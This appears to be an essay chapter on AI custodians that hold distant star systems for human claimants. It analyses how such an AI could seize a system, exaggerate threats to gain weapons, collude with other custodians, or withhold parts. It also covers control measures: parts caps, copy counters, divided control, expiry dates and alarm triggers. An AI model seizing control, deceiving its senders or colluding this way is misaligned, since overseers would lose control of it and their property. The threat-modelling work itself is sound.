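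Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), describes a power plant built next to a coal mine. Ten years into a long contract, the plant needs low-ash coal, which the contract doesn't require. The mine's owner is free to keep supplying dirtier coal, and can demand a high price for switching because bringing coal from elsewhere would be expensive. Economists call this hold-up. The plant's owner could have prevented it by buying the mine at the start, since the owner of a mine can order cleaner coal and dismiss a manager who refuses.

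Hart points out that buying a mine would not be worth much if its manager were indispensable, because the manager could demand a huge raise for obeying. Claimants who win title to a distant star are in this position. They own the star, but replacing the probe that manages it could take 11,000 years.

Hart also considers managers who can pocket a project's earnings. A lender can still get paid if it can seize the assets, because a manager who wants the later earnings has to keep up the payments. But the threat of seizure fails in the project's last period. Suppose the assets will earn $100 next year and then be worthless, and the lender could sell them today for $60. The lender can't rely on a promise of a share of the $100, because next year nothing would stop the manager from keeping it all. The lender therefore sells now, and $40 of value is lost.

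Handing over a system is the custodian's last dealing with the claimants. Until then it may want news, designs or spare parts from Earth, but afterwards it gains nothing more from having been honest. Claimants who expect this might sensibly settle for less, as the lender does. They may prefer an undeveloped system they can probably recover to a developed one they might not.

The use of force is particularly hard to govern by contract. Hart and two colleagues studied private prisons, whose contracts with American governments cover food, hygiene and health care in some detail. They found the contracts much weaker on when guards may use force and how well qualified guards must be, so a company can save money by hiring unskilled staff. Hart cites evidence that private prisons are more violent. By the same reasoning, he and his colleagues would let private companies collect rubbish but not run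 the army or the police.

A dormant seed's orders can be short because it is allowed to do little. Unlocking the factory adds decisions about what to build and from which rock, and weapons add decisions about whom to fire on. Each level of custody therefore leaves more to the custodian's judgement.

This matters less if the custodian wants what the claimants want. The owner of Hart's coal mine exploits gaps in the contract for profit, which an AI need not want. But the claimants needed a custodian because they disagree with one another, so even a custodian with no interests of its own will often have to fill a gap in a way that favours somebody.

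### Guards strong enough to rule

Political scientists call the military version of this problem the guardianship dilemma. Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, asks how a military can be strong enough to do anything civilians ask, yet subordinate enough to do only what they authorise. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, cite a figure that coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the irregular changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

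Democracies have managed better, partly through habit. Feaver's *Right or Wrong?* (2025), which reviews 30 years of American experience, emphasises the norm that civilians have the right to be wrong. A custodian would need to accept this norm even if it has excellent reasons to think that the new owners are about to ruin a star system. If it hands over control only to people whose plans it approves of, it has become the ruler.

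Governments that don't trust their armies often weaken them on purpose. They promote officers for loyalty, restrict communication between branches, or set up rival forces. Political scientists call these measures coup-proofing. Powell (2017) cites studies which find that coup-proofing can make coups less likely and that it substantially weakens the military.

The evidence on wars supports this. Narang and Talmadge (2018), in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, find that regimes that coup-proof their armies are substantially less likely to win wars against other states, even after allowing for material strength and type of government. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs*, armies that excluded officers for reasons other than merit were about three times as likely to be defeated, while ideological training and the presence of paramilitary forces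 had no significant effect. These correlations can't fully separate the damage done by coup-proofing from the effects of whatever made rulers fear a coup, but they suggest that some precautions weaken an army much less than others.

In *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) argue that coup-proofing harms soldiers' initiative and coordination between units. In their view, an army fights less effectively the more coup-proofed it is relative to its opponent. A custodian that needs three separate AIs to agree before it fires may likewise lose to a rival's probe that has only one, even if the custodian has the equipment to win.

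Rival forces look like the most useful precaution for a probe. According to a Hamilton College summary of her research, the political scientist Erica De Bruin found that such forces make coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. But creating them can provoke the army. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* describes a chapter of De Bruin's later book in which new rival forces are associated with more coup attempts. The senders could avoid this provocation by installing all the rival forces before launch.

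*Recouping after Coup-Proofing* argues that leaders who have weakened their armies to prevent coups compensate by forming alliances and pursuing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A custodian that couldn't fight well might similarly rely on threatening to wreck the system if anyone invaded. That would endanger the claimants' property, which the threat was meant to protect.

### Whether a common enemy keeps guards loyal

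McMahon and Slantchev think the usual statement of the dilemma is flawed. A general who overthrows the government inherits its enemies, so a serious outside threat should make a coup less attractive. They test the idea with a model of a ruler and a general.

Let the ruler's own guards have strength 1, the general's forces strength x and the outside threat strength T. The general beats the guards with probability x/(x + 1) and the outside threat with probability x/(x + T). Ruling is worth 1 to the general, loyal service is worth w, and defeat is worth nothing. Attempting a coup costs k. The general stays loyal if

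T ≥ (x ÷ k) × [x ÷ (x + 1) − (w + k)]

In their illustrations, w is 0.25 and k is 0.30. With these values, a general four times as strong as the guards stays loyal if the outside threat is at least 3.3 times as strong as the guards. For a general nine times as strong as the guards, the threat must be at least 10.5 times as strong as them (author's calculation). A ruler who knows T can therefore avoid a coup while hiring the most competent general available and providing as many troops as loyalty allows.

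Trouble starts when the general knows the threat better than the ruler does. A ruler who prepares for a large threat that turns out to be small gives the general the means and the motive for a coup, while one who prepares too little keeps the army loyal but may lose. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about the threat causes disloyalty, while the threat itself tends to prevent it. Talmadge and Piplani (2016) provide some support in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, finding that the risk of a coup falls during long wars between states.

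The model is a good challenge to the traditional view of armies, but it makes an armed custodian look worse. Most held systems will have no enemy nearby for most of the wait. The custodian will also know far more about any threat than its senders do, because it has the telescopes and its reports take years to arrive, so it can exaggerate the threat if it wants more weapons.

The claimants also have no guards on site for the custodian to defeat. If its takeover is certain to succeed, the condition for loyalty simplifies: its chance of beating the outside threat must be at most k ÷ (1 − w). This is 40% with the same illustrative values (author's calculation). The custodian would therefore be loyal only if it would probably lose the system to a rival, so there would be no point in sending it as a guard.

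*Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine, 2022) adds that guards can betray a ruler by standing aside. Competent armies often survive a change of regime, so they may have little reason to save the old one. Paine argues that a competent army will be loyal only if the outsiders threaten the whole elite, including the army's officers. A rival settler could likewise offer the custodian a continued role if it hands over its factory. This is one reason to prefer an AI custodian that does not care about its own survival, since the offer would not tempt it.

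### Breakout time and response time

If a custodian can't be trusted completely, the claimants might hope to catch it in time. Breakout time is how long a custodian needs to go from what it is permitted to have to what it could use to seize control. Suppose that a dormant seed unlocks its own factory d light-years from its supervisor. The news takes d years to arrive, and a force travelling at half the speed of light takes another 2d years to reach the seed, so

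response time = d + 2d = 3d

Armstrong and Sandberg's builder dismantles Mercury in 31 years, so help from a supervisor more than about 10 light-years away would arrive too late. Help from 1,000 light-years away would arrive almost 3,000 years late.

Custodians that start with more equipment need less time. The table gives the greatest distance from which help could arrive before a custodian finished the work. The first row uses Armstrong and Sandberg's figure, and the others use the simplified Mercury model. The last column gives the limit for a hypothetical force travelling at light speed.

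| What the custodian starts with | Time to a full swarm | Limit at half light speed | Limit at light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked factory, building heavy collectors | 31 years | 10 light-years | 16 light-years |
| Pilot plant, building heavy collectors | 21 years | 7 light-years | 11 light-years |
| Locked factory, building foil collectors | 12 years | 4 light-years | 6 light-years |
| Pilot plant and a full stock of foil | Up to 5 years | 1.7 light-years | 2.5 light-years |

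(The distances are the author's own calculations. The times leave out the years that the last newly made collectors need to reach their orbits.)

Even at Proxima Centauri, 4.2 light-years away, a force from Earth would arrive too late to stop a seed that built with foil.

These limits overstate how far away help can be and still arrive in time. A custodian can fight off a small force with a pilot plant instead of a full swarm. The plant takes 15 years to build, which cuts the distance to 5 light-years. That figure also assumes the supervisor notices the breach at once, even though the plant uses very little rock. If the supervisor notices when an eighth of the planet is gone, the custodian needs only two more years, and help has to come from within two-thirds of a light-year.

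Slower industry would not solve the problem. Even the slowest version of the Mercury model, which takes 240 years, would extend useful supervision to only 80 light-years.

Dormancy alone is therefore a weak safeguard. In the simplified model, keeping the factory locked adds 15 years to the breakout time of a custodian with a pilot plant, which extends the range of useful supervision by 5 light-years. Dormancy also depends on the custodian obeying the order to stay dormant, and it may not obey. To protect a distant system, the lock has to work without help from Earth.

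A late response would also face a larger problem than the original breach. If the rogue custodian launched its own probes at half the speed of light after 31 years, they would have spread almost 1,500 light-years by the time a force arrived from 1,000 light-years away. People around the Sun would at least have about 1,000 years' warning, since they would hear about the breach after 1,000 years and the first rogue probes could not reach them until about 1,000 years later (author's calculation).

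### Weighing rivals against the custodian

Arming a custodian makes it less likely that a rival takes the system and more likely that the custodian keeps it. A simple formula combines the two:

value kept = (1 + b)(1 − r)(1 − s)

In the formula, b is the gain from building early, as a share of the system's value, r is the chance that a rival takes the system during the wait, and s is the chance that the custodian keeps it. The formula treats either outcome as a complete loss. If an outsider captures the probe, the claimants should count the loss under either r or s, not both.

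Nobody knows r or s, so the numbers in the table are illustrative. In this example, b is the same for the armed and unarmed custodians, so it does not affect the comparison.

| How likely rivals are | Unarmed custodian | Armed custodian | Arming stops paying when armed s exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly likely | r = 10%, s = 1%, value 0.891 | r = 2%, s = 5%, value 0.931 | 9.1% |
| Rare | r = 1%, s = 1%, value 0.980 | r = 0.2%, s = 5%, value 0.948 | 1.8% |

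In the first row, weapons are worth having even though they make the custodian five times as likely to keep the system. In the second row, they prevent the same proportion of seizures, but there are too few seizures to justify the added danger. As a rough rule, arming the custodian is worthwhile if it reduces r by more than it increases s.

Weapons might also reduce r by less than their designers expect. If arming the custodian provoked rivals into launching early and in secret, r might fall only from 10% to 7%. The value kept would then be 0.884, slightly less than with an unarmed custodian (author's calculation).

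Building without weapons is a poor choice. Even for a thousand-year wait, b is at most about one in ten million. If an unlocked factory raised s from 1% to 2% and left r at 10%, the value kept would fall from 0.891 to 0.882. On these numbers, the main reason to build is that a custodian needs power to defend itself.

### When every probe has the same flaw

The formula covers one system, but the senders would probably launch many probes of the same design. Suppose 100 custodians hold one system each, and each has a 5% chance of keeping it. The claimants lose five systems on average, whether the failures are independent or caused by a flaw in the shared design. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all 100 is about 1 in 10¹³⁰. If a shared flaw would make every custodian keep its system, that chance is 5%, and otherwise the claimants lose none.

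Someone who only wanted to keep as many systems as possible on average would not care whether failures were scattered or came from a shared flaw. Most people would care, because the difference between no systems and ten matters more to them than the difference between 90 and 100. One way to represent this is to value holdings by the square root of the share kept, so that a quarter of the systems is worth half as much as all of them. The average value is then about 0.975 with scattered failures and 0.95 with a shared flaw. A claimant with these preferences would accept a certain loss of almost ten systems to avoid the risk of a shared flaw, about twice as many as scattered failures would take on average (author's calculation).

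This weakens the case for weapons if rivals seize systems one at a time while the custodians all fail together or not at all. Under those assumptions, and valued by the square root, the unarmed fleet in the table's first row scores 0.939 and the armed fleet 0.940, so arming has almost no advantage. Arming now becomes the worse choice when armed s exceeds 5.1%, instead of 9.1%. A claimant who feared total loss more strongly would leave the fleet unarmed. The original comparison still holds if one rival could take every system at once, because rivals would then threaten total loss too (author's calculation).

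The most serious routes to a takeover can affect every probe. Senders who keep the key control all the probes, as does anyone who steals it, and a mistake in training the AI goes into every copy. Boarding parties and random copying errors mostly affect one system at a time. Claimants can absorb those losses by pooling their holdings, but pooling doesn't help if every system is lost.

Scattered failures also leave someone nearby to respond. Stars near the Sun are typically about five light-years apart, so an honest neighbour could learn of a breach and reach the rogue custodian within 15 years, about half the time the rogue needs to dismantle a planet. A shared flaw removes this safeguard because the neighbour has it too.

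## Limits on building and triggers for doing more

Help from Earth would arrive too late, so the senders have to limit a custodian before it leaves. A rule in its standing orders works only if the custodian is loyal, but withholding a part it needs for building limits even a disloyal one, at least until it learns to make the part.

### Leaving parts out

The simplest limit is to send no factory. The custodian then can't build a swarm, arm itself or copy itself, and an intruder gains little by capturing it. The claimants give up their early start, which is worth at most about a millionth of a Sun-like star's light. Losing the means of repair matters more, because a custodian that can't replace worn parts may no longer work when its orders arrive.

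A partial factory could still make most repairs. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a craft of under 100 kilograms that makes about 70% of its own mass from local material and brings its microchips from home. The craft doesn't make its own chips because machines that print electronics are heavy and complex, but senders could also use this dependence to limit copying. If a 100-kilogram machine needs 30 kilograms of imported parts, a stock of 300 kilograms allows ten copies.

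The same method could limit collectors. Suppose each one covers 100 square kilometres and needs a one-gram controller to steer it. The pilot plant described earlier would need 420 kilograms of controllers, which would add about 1.4 tonnes to the launch mass of a seed that brakes from a tenth of light speed with a fusion rocket. A full swarm would need 420 million tonnes (author's calculation), so a custodian with only the original 420 kilograms would have to stop at a pilot plant.

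A custodian without chips could make cruder controllers. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, proposes building a replicator's memory from magnetic cores because the Moon has the materials for them. Computers used this kind of memory from about 1955 to 1975. A cubic metre of cores holds only about a megabit, but steering a mirror may not take much memory. A lack of chips would therefore delay a determined custodian but not stop it, and nobody can predict how long the delay would last.

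### Counting copies

Ellery's main proposal is a cap on copying, modelled on telomeres, the ends of chromosomes that shorten whenever a cell divides. Each machine carries a strip of blank memory cells and physically removes one before it makes a new generation. The offspring inherit the shortened strip, and copying stops when no cells are left. If every machine makes two offspring per generation, the population after i generations is

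P = (1 + 2)^i

Thirteen generations give about 1.6 million machines. Twenty-four give 282 billion, more than one for every star in the galaxy. (Ellery's figure of 424 billion doesn't follow from the formula.)

The weak point is a second counter, which limits each machine to two offspring per generation. If it sticks, the machine can copy itself without limit, which Ellery compares to cancer. Making 1.6 million machines takes about 1.6 million copies, so if the counters fail once in a million copies, there is an 80% chance of at least one runaway. At the same failure rate, a custodian that stops after four generations has 81 machines and a risk of about 1 in 12,500 (author's calculation).

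Researchers disagree about how reliably probes would copy themselves. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, answers the fear of a "technological cancer" by pointing out that the world's computers copy immense amounts of data with negligible undetected error, while exploring the galaxy would take only about 100 billion replications. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, accepts that a precise probe is possible but argues that designers would have no reason to build one, so the copies would deteriorate until expansion stopped. That may be true of explorers who only want to reach more stars, but the senders of a custodian have a strong reason to make copying precise, since a faulty copy could take their property.

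Even a perfect counter of copies wouldn't limit how much a custodian builds, because one machine can build a swarm of any size without copying itself. A limit on the custodian's total power or on the rock it may mine would restrict more kinds of building. Ellery thinks that kill switches that cut off a centrally supplied resource would not work for interstellar probes, but they could work for a custodian that stays in one system, where all its machines draw on the same stock of controllers. Limiting what a custodian builds would waste only a tiny amount of starlight.

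### Power without long reach

A custodian could have collectors but no launcher, so it could not send out probes or fast projectiles. The claimants would lose nothing in the held system, though they would have to build a launcher if they wanted to go further. Armstrong and Sandberg consider launching probes with coilguns or lasers. Inspectors could easily recognise a coilgun built for this, because the machine that throws rock off Mercury only has to reach about 4.2 kilometres a second, and a tenth of light speed is 7,000 times faster (author's calculation).

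Defensive lasers complicate a ban on launchers because they could also launch sails, and Wiblin expects any responsible owner to put them on a Dyson swarm. The ban therefore depends on the limit on mirrors described earlier, and neighbours would find that limit hard to check.

Keeping the mirrors small leaves less time for defence. As Wiblin points out, a slight push adds up over a long flight. Making a projectile miss takes a sideways speed of 116 metres per second if it is pushed a day before impact, but only 0.3 metres per second if it is pushed a year before.

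In practice a defender would rarely have the year. By the time light from a projectile moving at 90% of light speed reaches the defender, the projectile has covered nine-tenths of the same distance. Limiting a laser's range to 300 AU therefore loses nothing against such a projectile unless the defender's telescopes can spot it from beyond 3,000 AU. Against a projectile at a tenth of light speed, the same laser has 17 days to push it (author's calculation). Limiting defences to short range gives up little against a few projectiles, but more against a heavy bombardment, because the defender has less time to deal with each one.

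### Dividing control within a system

The senders could give the power plant to one custodian and the weapons to another, so that neither could take over alone. The economist Thomas Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, criticised a similar idea called "strategic escrow", in which international supervisors would store nuclear warheads far from their missiles. An attacker could then disable the force by destroying the missile, the warhead or the route between them. If attacks on each of the three had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 27% (author's calculation).

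A small energy reserve would reduce this weakness. With a day's notice, deflecting 100 of the one-tonne projectiles considered earlier takes 4 × 10¹⁵ joules, about a megaton of TNT. About 300,000 tonnes of hydrogen and oxygen would store that much energy (author's calculation). The armed custodian could then respond to a sudden attack alone, but would need the other's power for a longer defence, such as burning a ship that takes a year to arrive. Dividing weapons and power between custodians fails if both run the same AI and go rogue together, or if the one with the power plant demands favours in return for powering the weapons.

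Rival claimants could also each send a custodian to the same system. The main advantage over a distant supervisor is that a custodian 30 AU away would learn of a breach in about four hours, while a supervisor at even a neighbouring star would learn of it years later. If each of three custodians has an independent 5% chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least two are disloyal is 0.7%, but the chance that at least one is disloyal is 14%. Three custodians are therefore safer than one only if two honest ones can contain a disloyal third. They would have to act early, because a custodian that secretly began the fast phase of building two years before an otherwise equal custodian would have about seven times as much power (author's calculation).

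Custodians that can restrain one another can also collude. For example, three of them might divide the system among the claimants who sent them and leave everyone else with nothing.

### Expiry dates and scuttling

Forethought suggests an expiry date for its nightwatchmen. This would prevent a custodian from ruling a system forever, as long as the custodian obeys the date or depends on something that runs out. Imported controllers could also limit the custodian's rule if the senders packed only enough spares for a thousand years.

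Protection also ends on that date, whether or not the owners are ready, and a rival can plan for it. A settlement ten light-years away, with ships that travel at half the speed of light, would launch them 20 years early so that they arrived as the weapons expired. The claimants could prevent a rival from timing its arrival this way by instead giving the weapons a one-in-a-thousand chance of shutting down each year, but there would then be almost a 10% chance of losing the defences in the first century (author's calculation).

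The custodian could also disable equipment that someone is about to capture or misuse, for example by melting its mirrors. This protects the neighbours but leaves the claimants without defences when they most need them. A rival who learned the trigger could stage a boarding, wait for the custodian to wreck its own weapons, and then send the real settlers. Turning the collectors edge-on to the star would be a better first step, since it cuts the power and the custodian can reverse it. A disloyal custodian won't disable itself, so someone else must hold the shutoff control, which an attacker could also steal.

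### A seed that builds only when a rival comes

All these limits allow some building in advance. A conditional design would instead keep the factory locked until the seed detected an approaching rival, so most systems would stay untouched.

Schelling's account of nuclear disarmament shows why the lock resolves little. He said Switzerland doesn't really have an army, but "could have one tomorrow if it decided today". He argued that what matters is how many weapons a government could produce and how soon. On Armstrong and Sandberg's model, a dormant seed could produce a full swarm of heavy collectors in 31 years.

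The seed finishes in time only if its warning is longer than the build. With the earlier formula for warning time, a rival travelling at a fraction β of the speed of light must start at a distance of at least

d = T × β ÷ (1 − β)

where T is the build time in years and d is in light-years. The table gives this distance for a full swarm, a pilot plant, and a custodian that already has a stockpile to unfold (author's calculation).

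| Rival's speed | Full swarm (31 years) | Pilot plant (15 years) | Unfolding a stockpile (5 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 3.4 light-years | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 31 | 15 | 5 |
| 80% | 124 | 60 | 20 |
| 90% | 279 | 135 | 45 |
| 99% | 3,070 | 1,485 | 495 |

Faster building shortens the distances proportionally, but the gain comes mostly from doing the work before the alarm, and a seed that has already filled a warehouse with collectors is no longer dormant.

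If the seed misses the launch, these distances are measured from where the rival is when a telescope first detects it. In a later survey of probes' detectable traces, Ellery cites the engineer Robert Zubrin's estimates of how far away telescopes could detect a ship's engine: about one light-year for X-rays from a fusion rocket, 100 for visible light from an antimatter rocket and 1,000 for radio waves from a magnetic sail. Haqq-Misra, Schwieterman and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for technosignatures in exoplanetary systems with current and future missions*, interpret Zubrin's work as giving hundreds of light-years for visible light and thousands for radio, but say the limits for real telescopes need more work. By the figures Ellery cites, none of these engines would be detectable at the 3,070 light-years required for the fastest rival.

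Launches are harder to see than these figures suggest. A rocket leaving for the seed's star points its exhaust away from that star, and a probe launched by a coilgun has no exhaust. Braking is much easier to see, even without a rocket. Millidge points out, in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes, that a magnetic sail's drag radiates in every direction.

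A ship that brakes from half the speed of light at a hundredth of Earth's gravity starts braking 15 light-years out and takes 56 years to stop. A seed that saw the first light of braking would have 41 years before the ship arrived, enough to build a full swarm. But if the seed relied on detecting a fusion rocket's X-rays, it would notice the ship only in the last light-year, with 13 years left. A similar ship braking from a tenth of light speed would give nine years' warning (author's calculation). The one-tonne seed considered earlier would give about one year, and a projectile would give no such warning because it doesn't brake.

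A locked factory would therefore be ready for very little besides a large, slow-braking ship with a conspicuous engine, so a rival that knew this would send something small.

### False alarms and staged ones

A seed that starts building in response to an alarm needs a definition of what counts as an alarm. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) recommend looking for all kinds of anomalies, without deciding beforehand what alien technology should look like. That works for astronomers, who can spend years on each candidate, but a seed that unlocked its factory at every anomaly would soon dismantle a planet without good reason. Ellery gives examples of how easily nature and technology could be confused. Dust around a star glows much like a Dyson swarm would, and fast radio bursts could conceivably be beams that push sails, although astronomers attribute them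 to magnetars, a type of dead star.

Suppose a rival approaches a given system once every 100,000 years on average, and a false alarm occurs once every 10,000. Ten out of eleven alarms are then false, and 100 such seeds would start about ten needless builds in a thousand years (author's calculation). If a bright event visible to all the seeds caused a false alarm, they might all start building at once.

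Two telescopes could rule out most natural causes by measuring the source's distance, because few natural objects would be close, bright and slowing down. If the telescopes were 100 AU apart, an object one light-year away would appear to shift by about five arcminutes between them, roughly a sixth of the width of the full Moon, while a source 1,000 light-years away would shift a thousand times less (author's calculation).

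Staging an approach would still work, because a decoy really is close and slowing down. A rival might send one to expose hidden factories, and a claimant might send one to get collectors built before the others can object. A decoy also takes relatively little energy. A one-tonne craft braking from a tenth of light speed must lose about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy, while pulling Mercury apart takes four trillion times as much (author's calculation).

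The conditional design could also spread alarm. Schelling predicted that a world which had abolished nuclear weapons would contain a dozen countries with hair-trigger plans to rebuild them, each ready to attack the others' facilities first, and that "the urge to preempt would dominate". Conditional seeds would face a similar risk. If each treated building next door as rival expansion, a single false alarm could set off its neighbours about five years later, then their neighbours, and after a century it might have reached every seed within 100 light-years. To prevent this, the standing orders would have to exempt other custodians' building, but a rogue custodian could exploit that exemption.

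Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings (2012) wants any treaty abolishing nuclear weapons to include clear rules for how major powers might rearm after a violation. A custody agreement needs the same kind of rules, with each step proportionate to the evidence. A first sighting might justify more telescopes, but only a confirmed approach should unlock controllers for a larger plant. The agreement also has to require the custodian to shrink the plant afterwards, or every alarm will leave the custodian permanently stronger.

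### One system tested three ways

Take a Sun-like star 1,000 light-years from Earth, with a possible rival ten light-years away. Because a lone seed gives only about a year's warning, this custodian builds a small power plant on arrival and grows only when triggered. The plant is a thousandth the size of the pilot plant, which still gives it 1.3 × 10¹⁴ watts, over six times humanity's present use. Its collectors cover about the area of Switzerland and use up a rock 600 metres across. The mining takes seven years, and the last collectors start work five years later. (All figures for this system are the author's own, from the models already described.)

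| Feature | Choice |
|---|---|
| Level | Armed, with a small power plant |
| Control | Three AIs of different design from three rival claimants: one runs the plant, one the weapons and one holds the imported parts |
| Weapons | A one-kilometre mirror and stored energy for 100 deflections |
| Spares | A second set of collectors, folded and hidden, and weapon parts for a thousand years |
| Trigger | Two telescopes place an unannounced, braking craft within a light-year, and at least two of the AIs agree; an unexplained attack also counts |
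| Response | The third AI releases 420 kilograms of controllers, enough to grow to a pilot plant, and takes them back afterwards |

All three AIs must be able to authenticate any later order from Earth. The senders must also check the AIs' loyalty before launch, since nobody can do so afterward.

If a slow rival sends a 10,000-tonne ship at a tenth of light speed, braking at a hundredth of Earth's gravity, the custodians see it about nine years before it arrives. They agree that nobody announced it and start to grow. About half a pilot plant is working when the ship stops, which should be enough to hold it in a distant orbit while they find out who is aboard. If the rival sends a one-tonne seed instead, they have no time to grow. But the small plant can heat the seed to more than 3,000 K at 9.5 AU, two months before it lands, so the custodians have most of a year to decide.

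All this assumes that the custodians see the seed arrive. Vidal and colleagues cite estimates ranging from 5 to 300 tons a day for the matter falling on Earth, so even here nobody tracks every small arrival. If a seed lands unseen, the custodians have about 12 years to find it before it can match their plant.

Suppose the same neighbour fires projectiles at 90% of light speed. The custodians would have 1.1 years' warning if they saw the launch, but they would probably miss it and have only minutes or hours. Each projectile that gets through destroys one of 420 collectors, so a few hits do little harm, but several hundred could wipe out the plant. The custodians then unfold their spare set.

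The settlers follow at half the speed of light and brake at a tenth of Earth's gravity, so their fusion engines become visible about three and a half years before they arrive. New collectors take five years to make, so the custodians can count on a larger plant only if the attack came well before the engines became visible. With the small plant they can stop a few light craft, but they would lose the system to a large fleet or to a neighbour with a full swarm. Preventing that would take far more building in every system, including the many that no rival ever approaches.

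If the AI running the plant turns disloyal and tries to expand it, it soon runs out of controllers. The other AIs learn of the attempt within hours and can burn its collectors before it works out how to make controllers itself. If the AI with the weapons turns disloyal, it has about a megaton of stored energy and no further supply. It could ruin whatever it can find, but the hidden spares and nearly all the rock would survive. The AI that holds the parts can refuse to release them, which leaves the system with only its small plant during an attack.

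Any two of the three custodians could seize the system together. If each carries an independent 5% risk, the chance of that is 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single custodian. A 1% chance of a flaw shared by all three would raise the total to about 1.7%, with most of the risk coming from the flaw.
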